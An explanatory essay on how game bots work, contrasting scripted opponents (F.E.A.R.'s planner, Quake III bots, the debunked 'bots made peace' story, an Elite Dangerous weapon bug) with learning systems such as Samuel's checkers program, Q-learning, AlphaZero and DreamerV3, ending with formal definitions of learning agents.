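If a soldier's gun is empty, the planner can look for actions that would kill the enemy. Shooting would work, but the soldier must reload first. Punching would also work, but he must first run to the enemy. The planner finds the plan with the lowest total weight using A*, a search method that games also use to find routes across a map. Suppose that running has a weight of 3 and every other action has a weight of 1. Reloading and shooting then total 2, while running and punching total 4, so the soldier reloads. If he has no ammunition either, the only plan left is to run up and punch, although nobody wrote a rule that soldiers without ammunition should charge.

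Orkin illustrates this with three characters that have the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. A soldier patrols a warehouse until he sees the player and then shoots. An assassin, who can lunge but not shoot, runs through the warehouse under a cloak, clings to a wall and jumps down on the player. A rat has no action that could kill anyone, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat only patrols.

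Planning also makes late changes safer. Late in developing an earlier game, *No One Lives Forever 2*, the team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit the state machine inside every goal. In *F.E.A.R.*, Orkin writes, the team could have added one action for turning on lights and made light a precondition for walking somewhere.

Planning takes processor time, as Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* acknowledges, though it adds that characters who plan are better equipped for unexpected situations. A planner can still use only the actions it has, so the rat will never shoot anyone, but it may combine those actions in ways its designer didn't foresee. Ten actions allow 1,110 sequences of one to three steps, and although preconditions would rule out most of them, a designer is unlikely to have imagined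 all the rest.

### Surprises from combinations of rules

Developers write rules one at a time, but players see their combined effect, which is sometimes better than anything the developers wrote. Lancaster University's *F.E.A.R.: shortest path for realistic AI* explains that a squad manager in the game groups nearby soldiers and gives them goals, while the soldiers have no information about their squad-mates. An order to move to cover closer to the player can still produce a pincer movement, as if the soldiers had agreed to attack from two sides. The article adds that this took "no fancy machine learning methods".

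Unplanned behaviour can also be worse than what the designers intended. In *No One Lives Forever 2*, only the rules for working at a desk included the fact that a character was sitting down. When the player shot someone at a desk, Orkin recalls, the victim would finish his task, stand up and tuck the chair under the desk before dropping dead. Both sets of rules, for working and for dying, ran as written. Van Waveren noticed something similar in *Half-Life* (1998), where security guards shoot at enemies with little regard for who is in the way, and often hit their colleagues or the player.

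Rules can also reveal things that people have missed in their own work. Before a match, a program divides each *Quake III* map into areas and calculates which ones a player can reach from which others. During development, the team sometimes used it to find places that players could reach but weren't supposed to, and then sealed them off. The designers had missed these places in maps they built themselves, which fits Turing's remark that people who learn a fact don't see all its consequences.

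A bot that works through such consequences can easily appear to have learned them from experience. In one of van Waveren's test maps, an item lies behind bars, the button that opens them lies behind more bars, and so on several times over. The bot adds each button it needs to a list of goals, then works back through the list from the most recent. Without this list, it would return to the item too early and go round in circles forever, because the bars close again after four seconds. The map contains the information about which button opens which bars, and the program looks it up. Van Waveren saw no point in trial and error, since it would only give the bot the same knowledge.

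All of these cases exceed what the designers expected without enlarging the policy space, and a corpse that tidies away its chair also goes against what the designers wanted.

### The bots that made peace

The most famous story about bots outgrowing their script involves the *Quake III* bots. In 2011 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan wrote that he had set up a server in 2007 with 16 bots fighting each other, then forgotten about it. He claimed that four years later he found them all standing still. HuffPost's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War On Pirate's Server* describes his account, in which each bot had a 512 MB AI file, for a total of 8 GB. The bots turned to look at him as he walked around, and they stayed put even when he changed the map. When he fired a shot, they ran for the nearest weapons and killed him, and the server crashed.

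The press mostly accepted that the bots could learn. "They learn," wrote Crookes (2013) in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*, published in the *Independent*. T3, a technology magazine, told readers that the bots were coded to learn as people played. PCR's *Quake 3 Arena bots evolve to live in harmony* repeated the claim about 8 GB of learned tactics, but added that it could be a hoax. HuffPost had raised the same possibility, and later added an update saying that, according to a tip, the original post was a joke.

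The thesis shows that the events in the joke could not have happened. The characters' preferences stay fixed during play, so four years of fighting would not have changed them. Crookes also repeats a journalist's guess that the cause was a flaw in a neural network, but the bots have no neural network.

The released code is consistent with the thesis. When a match restarts and the bots stay on, Debian's copy saves 17 numbers describing each bot's last goal, including its type, who set it and where it was. As text, these take up a few hundred bytes at most, less than a millionth of 512 MB. When the map changes, the program wipes most of what a bot has stored about the current game, so a map change should have ended any truce the bots had agreed on. In the story, they went on standing there after the map changed.

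Four years of continuous play is doubtful too. The bug report *ioq3 server drops off master list after ~23 days* (signaljammed, 2011) quotes code from ioquake3, the community-maintained version, that restarts the server after just under 22 days, before its clock overflows. A server running that version would have restarted more than 60 times in four years.

Peace would be a strange outcome for these bots even with the genetic tuning switched on. If the program ranks bots by wins and losses, a single bot that shot in a population that never shoots would win its duels and pass on its numbers. The breeding code that runs when a bot joins also changes only its item preferences. It might lower a bot's preference for rocket launchers, but the rule to fire at a visible enemy would remain.

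Crookes asked Graeme Devine, whom the article describes as the coder who designed *Quake III Arena*, about the story. Devine said that the bots could eventually just stand around, but "probably due to a float error". Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so larger numbers leave fewer digits for the fraction. The bot code converts the server's clock from milliseconds to seconds and stores the result as a floating-point number. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so once the clock passes $2^{20}$ seconds, about 12 days, it can only represent times an eighth of a second apart. The bots act every tenth of a second, so two consecutive decisions can have the same recorded time, which makes rules that compare times unreliable.

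Devine's suggestion is therefore a plausible way for bots to stop moving, but it fits the story less well. In *Long uptime bug in quake3*, a forum discussion of servers left running too long, players reported choppy animations and grenades that bounced too low. One player blamed most of the trouble on the clock's count of milliseconds, which overflows and turns negative after about 25 days. Power-ups might then last almost indefinitely, and he had a recording of a grenade that bounced right through a map without exploding. None of the players mentioned bots that stopped fighting. It is also hard to see why a numerical fault that had paralysed 16 bots would clear up when somebody fired a gun. Devine also guessed that the bots "may be blind". Neither explanation is needed if the post was a joke.

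Researchers who wanted characters that learned in *Quake III Arena* had to add the learning themselves. Gerrits used a genetic algorithm and a related search method to train neural networks for capture-the-flag teams, and the trained teams beat the fuzzy-logic approach.

### The super weapons of *Elite Dangerous*

Devine was at least looking in a sensible place, because software faults can make scripted bots do extraordinary things. In 2016, players of *Elite Dangerous*, an online spaceship game by Frontier Developments, began to meet computer-controlled ships with weapons that were not supposed to exist. These weapons appeared after update 2.1, which introduced engineers who could modify weapons.

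In its *NPC AI update*, Frontier told players that a networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities" (NPC means non-player character). One result was a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. Frontier joked that it did not think the AI had become sentient, but its wording still makes it sound as though the AI had done the merging. Mark Allen, the programmer who found the fault, gave a rather different account in a forum thread, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. The fault involved a pointer, a stored memory address that a program uses to find data.

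1. Each weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values for things such as range and rate of fire, and it keeps a pointer to that block.
2. Before the update, the pointer always led to data loaded from the game's files. Allen changed the code so that it could also lead to a block built from a basic weapon plus modifications.
3. In a session with several players, one player's machine controls each computer-controlled ship. If the ship moves out of that player's range, another machine takes over.
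4. During some handovers, a particular order of events left the pointer leading to a different weapon's block. Allen put this down to some speed optimisations and his own misunderstanding of a networking function.
5. Some parts of the program now used the wrong block, while others still had the right weapon. A railgun might have the data of a slugshot, a weapon that fires 12 shots at once. The program would call for 12 shots, and the part that produced them would fire 12 railgun shots.

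Power use and heat also came from the wrong block, so they didn't limit strong weapons as they normally would. Sometimes the extra shots were only a visual effect on one player's screen, but in rarer cases they did real damage. Allen found that almost any two weapons could combine. His favourite was a huge plasma accelerator that fired on every frame because its pointer led to a beam laser's data.

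The game has checks for invalid data, but they did not catch the fault because the pointer always led to a real weapon's block. The fault affected only computer-controlled ships, because a player's ship never moves from one machine to another. From the outside, that pattern must have looked like good evidence that the AI had discovered something. The same update had also improved the ships' AI, so players who lost a fight could not easily tell whether the cause was better flying or a faulty weapon.

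Learning would have kept the combinations that worked and dropped the others, but Allen describes nothing that did this. The same fault would presumably have made a slugshot with a railgun's data fire too few shots, but players had little reason to complain about unusually harmless enemies. Frontier first removed the engineers' weapons from computer-controlled ships, which made the fault rarer, and then prepared a fix for the pointer. It stressed that it had not weakened the AI.

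The super weapons exceeded the designers' expectations and went against their purpose, although the ships had acquired no new skill. In a loose sense, the weapons also exceeded the interface, because an ordinary command to fire had an effect that nobody had intended.

### Behaviour that the authors hold back

A bot can also surprise players because its developers have limited some of its abilities. The *Quake III* program stores every player's position in memory, so a bot could always know where its opponents are. Van Waveren considered this cheating and limited what the bot could see. He also gave each character a reaction time and a maximum turning speed, because the commands a bot sends to the game have no such limits. He thought a perfect bot would be no fun to play against. Relaxing these settings makes the bot more dangerous immediately, without any learning.

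In *Alien: Isolation*, a 2014 horror game by Creative Assembly, the player spends many hours hiding from an alien on a space station. The alien's actions come from a behaviour tree. The designers locked some of its branches, which open during a single playthrough only when certain conditions are met.

Suppose a locked branch makes the alien search lockers. For the first few hours, the player can hide in lockers safely. Then the branch opens, and the alien begins to tear locker doors off. The designers wrote the search, the lock and the condition for opening it, but to the player the change looks much like learning, because the alien kept failing to find its prey and now does something that works. The condition might even be that the player has hidden in lockers ten times. The alien would then be responding to the player's habits, but in a way its designers had prepared. If the player relied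 on a trick that the designers hadn't thought of, the alien would keep falling for it, however often the player used it.

A separate program, often called the director, adds to the impression. It tracks the player's position and steers the alien towards that part of the station, where the alien has to find the player with its own simulated senses. Players who don't know about the director may conclude that the alien has worked out where they like to go.

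The alien's new behaviour surprises the player but not the designers who wrote it, so it stays within the limits they set. Players' impressions are also weak evidence of learning, because people infer a lot from small cues. Before *Quake III*, van Waveren wrote a bot called Omicron for the original *Quake*. Its characters had identical preferences and differed in little more than their outfits, names and chat lines, yet players often believed they had different personalities and skills.

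## How a learning bot changes its own play

Unlike the alien in *Alien: Isolation*, a learning agent might stop falling for a trick that its designers hadn't foreseen, because experience changes its policy. The change follows a learning rule that people wrote as part of the program. Learning bots differ greatly in how much of their play that rule can change.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. It usually took about 30 seconds a move on an IBM 704 computer. Samuel separately tested two ways of making it improve.

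He called the simpler one rote learning. The program saved positions from its games, each with the score its search had calculated. Reusing these scores saves time and deepens later searches. For example, a program that always searches three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, might store the resulting score for a position. If a three-move search in a later game ends at that position, the program uses the stored score, which already takes three further moves into account, so it has in effect looked six moves ahead. It then stores this six-move score for the position where the later search began, and another game can extend that to nine.

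Several of Samuel's early attempts failed because the program's scoring did not favor faster wins. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win. Once the program had stored them all as wins, every move would score the same, and it could move its kings back and forth indefinitely. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for each move the program passed it back, so that quick wins scored higher than slow ones and distant losses scored higher than immediate ones.

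The program also had to discard some stored positions, because searching them took time. Each position had an age that rose at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. When the age reached a maximum, the program deleted the position. By 1959 its magnetic tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that a real improvement in the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million.

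His other method, generalisation, changed the scoring formula instead of storing positions. The formula used 16 adjustable terms at a time, drawn from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. Many were loosely based on what checkers experts look for, but others, such as a measure of how the pieces were spread about one diagonal of the board, were unrelated to the usual checkers wisdom.

To improve the formula, the program needed a way to tell good scores from bad ones, but the formula was its only measure. Samuel used the search to check the scores. A score calculated by looking several moves ahead is usually more reliable than one calculated directly from the position on the board, even if both use the same formula. After each move, the program therefore compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score its search now returned. Samuel called the difference delta.

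Suppose the earlier score was 4 and the search now returns 7, so delta is +3. The formula was probably too pessimistic, so terms that counted in the program's favour should have had more weight and terms that counted against it less. The program made this correction indirectly. For each term, it kept a running record of how often the term's sign had agreed with the sign of delta, and it set the weights from these records. If the signs had disagreed more often than they agreed, the program reversed the term's sign. After every move, the term with the weakest record received a mark. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

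For practice, the program played against itself as two players that Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. This change was deliberately drastic because Alpha could reach a formula that was better than all similar ones but still far from the best, and small adjustments would never get Alpha away from it.

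The first 28 games were erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point. Bad play by the opponent often led to wrong adjustments, because a blunder improves the program's position for reasons unrelated to the formula. Samuel made the program adjust less when a position turned out better than predicted than when it turned out worse, and he had it replace terms every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. After 13 or 14 games, the program had found that many terms had started with the wrong sign.

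It could not correct everything, however, because Samuel computed the advantage in pieces separately and did not let the program change that term. He wrote that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose all their pieces, and the same learning rule would make it better at that.

A footnote gives another reason for fixing the piece-advantage term. A program adjusted to make its earlier scores match its later ones could end up scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which would be useless for choosing a move. The piece-advantage term prevents this because it changes during play.

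The program also could not invent new terms for its formula. Samuel wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do this, and that he had tried and failed to define some of the concepts experts seemed to use. The program could choose its 16 terms from the list of 38 in about 22 billion ways, even before setting the weights. But if a concept was missing from the list and no combination of the listed terms could stand in for it, practice could not add it to the formula.

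### How good the program was

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players, and the win became famous. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a more sober account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team built the much stronger checkers program Chinook.

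According to Schaeffer, Nealey won the state title four years after the game, so he was not a former champion when he played it, and he never played in the premier events. Chinook's analysis shows that the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king unopposed. On its 25th move, the program made a terrible blunder, which Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke. Nealey then missed his chance to draw.

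He played the program again the following year in six games by post, winning one and drawing five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players in the world championship match and lost all eight. Many writers still kept describing checkers as a game computers had mastered. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of a Canadian funding agency why it had rejected his application for checkers research. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

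Samuel's program was far below expert level, but it could still have learned to play better than he did, as he claimed.

### Q-learning

Samuel's method did not guarantee that the weights would settle on good values. Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning, which has such a guarantee, in his PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Royal Holloway credits the thesis with stimulating much later research. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the guarantee holds under certain conditions.

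The bot keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state (a situation in the game) and an action. The number, written $Q(s, a)$, estimates how much reward the bot will collect in total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. After each action, the bot changes one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right]$$

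The symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ is the state the bot was in, and $a$ is the action it took.
- $r$ is the reward it received straight away.
- $s'$ is the state in which it ended up.
- $\max_b Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$ is the highest value in the table for any action $b$ in that new state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence.

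Suppose the table gives a move the value 0.50. The bot makes the move and receives no reward, but the best action in the new state has the value 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the new value is

$$0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 1.0) = 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54$$

The move earned nothing by itself, but its value rose because it led somewhere good.

Repeating this step carries a reward at the end of a game back to the moves that made it possible. Take a tiny game in which three correct moves in a row earn a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. All values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the learning rate is now 0.5 so that the changes are easier to see. If the bot happens to play the three correct moves in every game, their values change like this:

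| After | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Game 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Game 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Game 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Very many games | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one game, only the third move has gained any value. In the second game, the second move gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because it leads to a state where the third move is already worth 0.5. The first move gains no value until the third game.

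The bot turns these numbers into a policy by using them to choose moves. Suppose the opening position also offers a move that ends the game immediately with a reward of 0.2, and the table already holds the correct value for that move. After game 3, a bot that picks the highest value would take the immediate 0.2, because the first move of the longer route is worth only 0.101. After game 4, it would take the longer route. No one programmed it to prefer the later reward, but the designer's choice of discount factor determines how much later rewards count. With a discount factor of 0.4, the first move of the longer route could never be worth more than 0.16, so the bot would take the immediate reward.

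The example also shows why a learning bot has to try moves that look bad. If it had always picked the move with the highest value from the start, it would have kept taking the 0.2 and never discovered the longer route. Watkins and Dayan's proof therefore assumes that the bot tries every action in every state infinitely often, that its learning rate shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly, and that it stores its values in a table. Under these conditions, the values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions in games that involve chance.

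Real training runs are finite, and a table for chess would be impossibly large, just as a dictionary of the right moves would be. A bot using a table would also learn nothing about one position from another that differed by a single pawn. A neural network avoids this because it uses the same parameters for every position, so adjusting them for one position also changes the values of others. Using a network gives up the guarantee, since Watkins had shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, but it often works anyway. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. DeepMind built that system using Q-learning.

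### The training loop of AlphaZero

AlphaZero learns differently, by using its own search as a teacher. Silver and colleagues trained its network, which outputs the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the estimated result $v$, with a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. From the current position, the program plays out lines of moves in its working memory. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good evaluations so far, and that it has not yet visited often.
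2. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds this value to the averages for the moves that led there.
3. After many such lines, the program counts how often it visited each move from the current position. The shares of the visits form a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
4. The program picks a move at random according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game. The result, $z$, is +1, 0 or −1.
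5. The learning rule adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. The program uses the adjusted network in its next games.

The last step makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The middle term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. The last term, in which $c$ is a constant, discourages very large parameters $\theta$.

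Suppose a position has two legal moves and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. The search visits them 80% and 20% of the time, because it finds that the second move loses a knight a few moves later. The middle part of the loss is then 0.69. If training shifts the network's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, that part falls to 0.59. If the network had predicted a result of 0.2 and the player went on to win, raising the prediction to 0.3 would reduce the first part of the loss from 0.64 to 0.49. The next time a similar position arises, the network will give the better move a higher probability before any search begins. The search can then look further ahead, where it may find other improvements for the network to learn.

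The loop depends on the search being better than the network alone. At the start of training, the network's parameters are random and its evaluations are worthless, so the first reliable information comes from the rules of the game. Near the end of a game, the search can reach checkmates, whose value doesn't depend on the network, and the rules determine the result of every finished game.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, tested each new version of its network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of the games. Samuel had used a similar safeguard, in which Beta took over Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won. AlphaZero keeps updating a single network and always plays with the latest version, without testing it against earlier ones first.

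AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. It also began to play all 12 of the most common human openings, though it had never seen a human game. Many players have taken an interest in the strategies it found.

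Samuel described two kinds of learning machine. A general one would start from a randomly connected network, while a specialised one would be highly organised and need reprogramming for every new application. He chose the specialised kind because he thought the general kind was far from practical. AlphaZero is much closer to the general kind. Its designers used the same learning rule and network architecture for chess, shogi and Go, and changed only one setting, the amount of random noise that makes it explore. They still had to supply each game's rules and encode its board and moves, and they trained a separate network for each game.

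### Learning inside a learned model

AlphaZero can look ahead only because its designers gave it the rules. In many video games, a bot receives a picture and has no way to calculate what the next picture will be. It can instead learn a model of the game and practise inside that model.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a system of this kind made up of three neural networks. The world model compresses what the bot observes into a short code. It also predicts how the code will change after each action, what reward will follow and whether the game will end. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.

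While the bot plays, the program stores its experience and uses it to train the world model. The actor then starts from moments in this experience and continues inside the world model for 16 predicted steps at a time. The critic estimates the reward beyond those steps. The learning rule makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. The actor and critic train mostly on predicted events, but the actor also plays the real game, which produces new data for the world model. Unlike AlphaZero, DreamerV3 does not search ahead when it plays.

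The team tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The best-known task is finding a diamond in *Minecraft*, a game about digging up materials and building things from them. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine one. To make the pickaxe, the player must first collect wood, craft a table, make a wooden pickaxe and then a stone one, and find and smelt iron. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Each attempt starts in a new, randomly generated world and lasts at most 30 minutes, or 36,000 steps.

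The team trained DreamerV3 ten times from scratch, without recordings of human play, and it found at least one diamond in every run within 100 million steps. Each run took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Three other learning algorithms the team tried found none. An earlier system, VPT, had obtained diamonds, but it learned from recorded human play and used 720 graphics processors for nine days.

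Scientific American (2025) described the result as around nine days of continuous play for a diamond. The bot played 64 copies of the game at once, so the total amount of play was larger. At the game's 20 steps per second, a single player would need about 58 days to play 100 million steps.

Although DreamerV3 found a diamond in every run, it did so in very few games. An earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that it obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of games, or one in 250, by the end of training. DreamerV3 had learned something that no other algorithm had learned from scratch, but it was far less reliable than a good human player.

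Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present a successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It learned entirely from recorded play and practised only inside its world model. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and a diamond in 0.7%. The two systems learned from different data, so these percentages cannot be used to tell which is better. But Dreamer 4 shows that a bot can practise a long sequence of actions without playing the real game.

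DreamerV3's designers made the task easier with changes that included letting the bot craft an item with a single command and making blocks break within a few steps. They sped up block breaking because it normally means holding down a mouse button in *Minecraft* for a few seconds, which can take hundreds of steps. An untrained bot that picks one of 25 actions at random would hold the button for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about $10^{-560}$, and a learning rule can't reinforce something that never happens.

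The rewards helped even more. The bot received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, from a log to the diamond itself, plus small adjustments for losing and regaining health. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for about 0.027 of its full value, and a reward 20 minutes away for about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. If the diamond had been the only reward, it would have had practically no influence on how the bot started a game. People who already knew the way to a diamond chose the milestones, which gave the bot something to learn from at every stage.

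Even so, DreamerV3 learned how its games work mostly by predicting them, and used rewards to decide how to act on that knowledge. Its performance fell less when the team stopped rewards from shaping the world model's internal representations than when they stopped the model from learning by reconstructing what it observed.

### What the designer still decides

All these bots changed their own play, but people had already decided what they could observe and do, what counted as success, which numbers could change and how. In Q-learning, for example, the designer chooses the lists of states and actions, the reward, the discount and the learning rate. The choices for the three complete systems look like this:

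| | Samuel's program | AlphaZero (chess) | DreamerV3 (*Minecraft*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The checkerboard and legal moves | The position, recent history and 4,672 conceivable moves | A small image, item counts, health and similar readings; 25 actions |
| Goal or reward | Piece advantage, with its sign fixed by hand | Win, draw or loss | 12 milestones and small changes for health |
| What learning can change | The choice, signs and weights of 16 terms from a list of 38 | The parameters of one network | The parameters of three networks |
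| Learning rule | Adjust terms by how well they agree with later scores | Match the search and the final result | Predict the game, then favour actions that do well in the predictions |
| Computing budget | 8 to 10 hours of play | 700,000 training steps on 5,064 TPUs | 100 million game steps, with nine days on one graphics processor |

The row on what learning can change matters most for the size of the policy space. Samuel had to think of every concept his program might use. A network's designers choose the number of parameters and how those parameters connect, and training can produce internal features that nobody listed. This removes the limit that frustrated Samuel, but AlphaZero's learning rule still can't add a layer to its network or a move to its list. Researchers have also used computers to discover new learning rules, but people wrote the search procedure.

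The available computing power also limits what a bot can learn. Its policy space may contain a policy that no practical amount of training would produce. If DreamerV3 had stopped training after a single day, it might never have found a diamond, even though its policy space would have been the same. A bot's failure to learn a skill therefore doesn't show on its own whether the skill was impossible for it or only required too much computation.

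### Why most commercial bots stop learning at release

Most studios ship opponents that don't learn from the people who play against them, although *Minecraft* shows that learning can work in a commercial game. Malte Skarupke, a former game AI programmer, explained in 2020 why studios mostly avoided machine learning for enemies. Some of his reasons apply even more strongly to learning after release.

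Control is a large part of why video game AI seldom uses machine learning. In *Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning*, Skarupke imagines a designer who complains that an enemy chases the player for too long. In a state machine, the programmer can add a timer to the chase state. A neural network has no chase state to edit. The programmer could penalise long chases and retrain it, but the enemy might then stop chasing altogether, or chase just as long as before if it had learned nothing better to do.

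Testing becomes harder too. If a bot keeps learning on every player's machine, each copy of the game could end up with a different policy that the studio has never tested. Players may also teach the bot badly. Skarupke warned a reader who suggested learning from players' data that people could "troll your AI" and make it learn nonsense. Samuel's program had a milder form of this problem when weak opponents accidentally misled it. A studio can avoid both problems by training a bot before release and shipping a frozen policy, which it can at least test.

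The bot may still not be fun to play against. Skarupke pointed out that in most games an enemy gives up if the player runs away for long enough, and a bot rewarded for catching the player would never learn to do that. Players also enjoy working out how an enemy behaves and getting better at beating it, which is harder if the enemy keeps changing. He thought that a bot strong enough to beat experts at the strategy game *StarCraft II* would be terrible in most of the game's single-player levels. In those levels, the player slowly takes apart an enemy that has an overwhelming force, and would lose almost immediately if that enemy played well.

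Skarupke's most obvious reason was that machine learning was too difficult for an ordinary studio. That reason has weakened since 2020, as DreamerV3's training on a single graphics processor suggests, but training on less hardware doesn't make an opponent more enjoyable or easier to correct.

Some studios therefore use learning for narrower tasks. Embark Studios used reinforcement learning to train the movement of the large walking robots in *ARC Raiders*, a shooting game it released in October 2025. Walking over rough ground suits this approach because it is tedious to script and fairly easy to reward. A studio that trains only an enemy's movement can still script when the enemy gives up a chase.

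## Where the line between scripted and learning falls

An enemy that learned to walk during development but is otherwise scripted is hard to classify as either a scripted or a learning agent. A learning agent is a bot whose experience makes lasting changes to its policy. But a policy already takes the whole history of a game as input, so it is not obvious what would count as a change in the policy itself. Several simpler tests avoid this problem, but each misclassifies some bots.

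### Simple tests and the bots that break them

Changing behaviour does not prove that a bot is learning, though it is the most obvious sign. Shannon's random chess player hardly ever plays the same game twice, yet it learns nothing. A learning bot may show no change for weeks, because if it has learned a better reply to a rare opening, nobody will notice until someone plays that opening.

Storing information is no better as a test of learning. A racing game might save every race so that players can watch it again, but the recordings don't affect how the computer drives if the driving program never reads them.

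Under the more careful definition in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns if its performance at some kind of task, by some measure, improves with experience. This correctly excludes the random player and the racing game. But Samuel's checkers program sometimes changed its formula for the worse after weak opponents blundered, and it would be odd to say that it was learning only when the changes improved its play. The definition also seems to cover a final boss that gets a stronger weapon after every ten matches, because its results would improve the more it played, even though nothing that happened in the matches made any difference.

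One repair is to ask what the bot would have done if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way to the one it chose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose someone now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. A mouse that discovers this over repeated trials and starts choosing left passes the test. A thermostat fails because it would behave the same way even if someone rewired the heater to cool the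 room.

Kenton and colleagues designed their test to identify agents rather than learners, and some systems that don't learn can pass it. If the developers of *F.E.A.R.* changed the planner's list of actions so that punches no longer killed, a soldier would immediately stop planning to punch people, without having thrown a punch. The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat passes if its designers are included, because they would have built it differently had they known about the heater. By the same reasoning, every scripted bot passes if its author is included.

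Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, instead measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions, which they call plasticity. For a game of $n$ steps in one environment, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits of information that the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. If an enemy is visible at random half of the time and a bot fires exactly when it sees one, each step adds one bit, so ten steps give a plasticity of 10. A bot that fires at random or in a fixed rhythm has a plasticity of 0.

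Plasticity is positive whenever some observation influences some action, so a *Quake III* bot has it simply because it shoots at enemies it can see. The measure also misses some learning. Every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its own actions determine what it will observe, so the observations add no information. The Q-learning bot gradually raised the values in its table in the three-move game, but that game is deterministic, so the bot's plasticity there is zero.

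The same paper suggests a variant that measures how much observations influence which policy an agent follows. This is closer to what people mean by learning, but it requires a list of policies for the agent to choose from.

### Base sets and learning rules

Such a list is central to the 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning by Abel and colleagues, which works as follows:

- A base set is any non-empty set of policies, which the paper calls base agents.
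- A learning rule, $\sigma$, takes the history so far and picks one member of the base set.
- The base set generates a bot's policy $\pi$ if some learning rule reproduces it, so that $\pi(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$ for every history $h$ that can occur. Here $\sigma(h)$ is the base agent that the rule picks, and $\sigma(h)(h)$ is what that agent does after the history $h$.
- The bot sometimes stops switching if there is at least one possible history after which it acts like a single base agent forever. If there is no such history, it never stops, and it is a continual learning agent relative to that base set.

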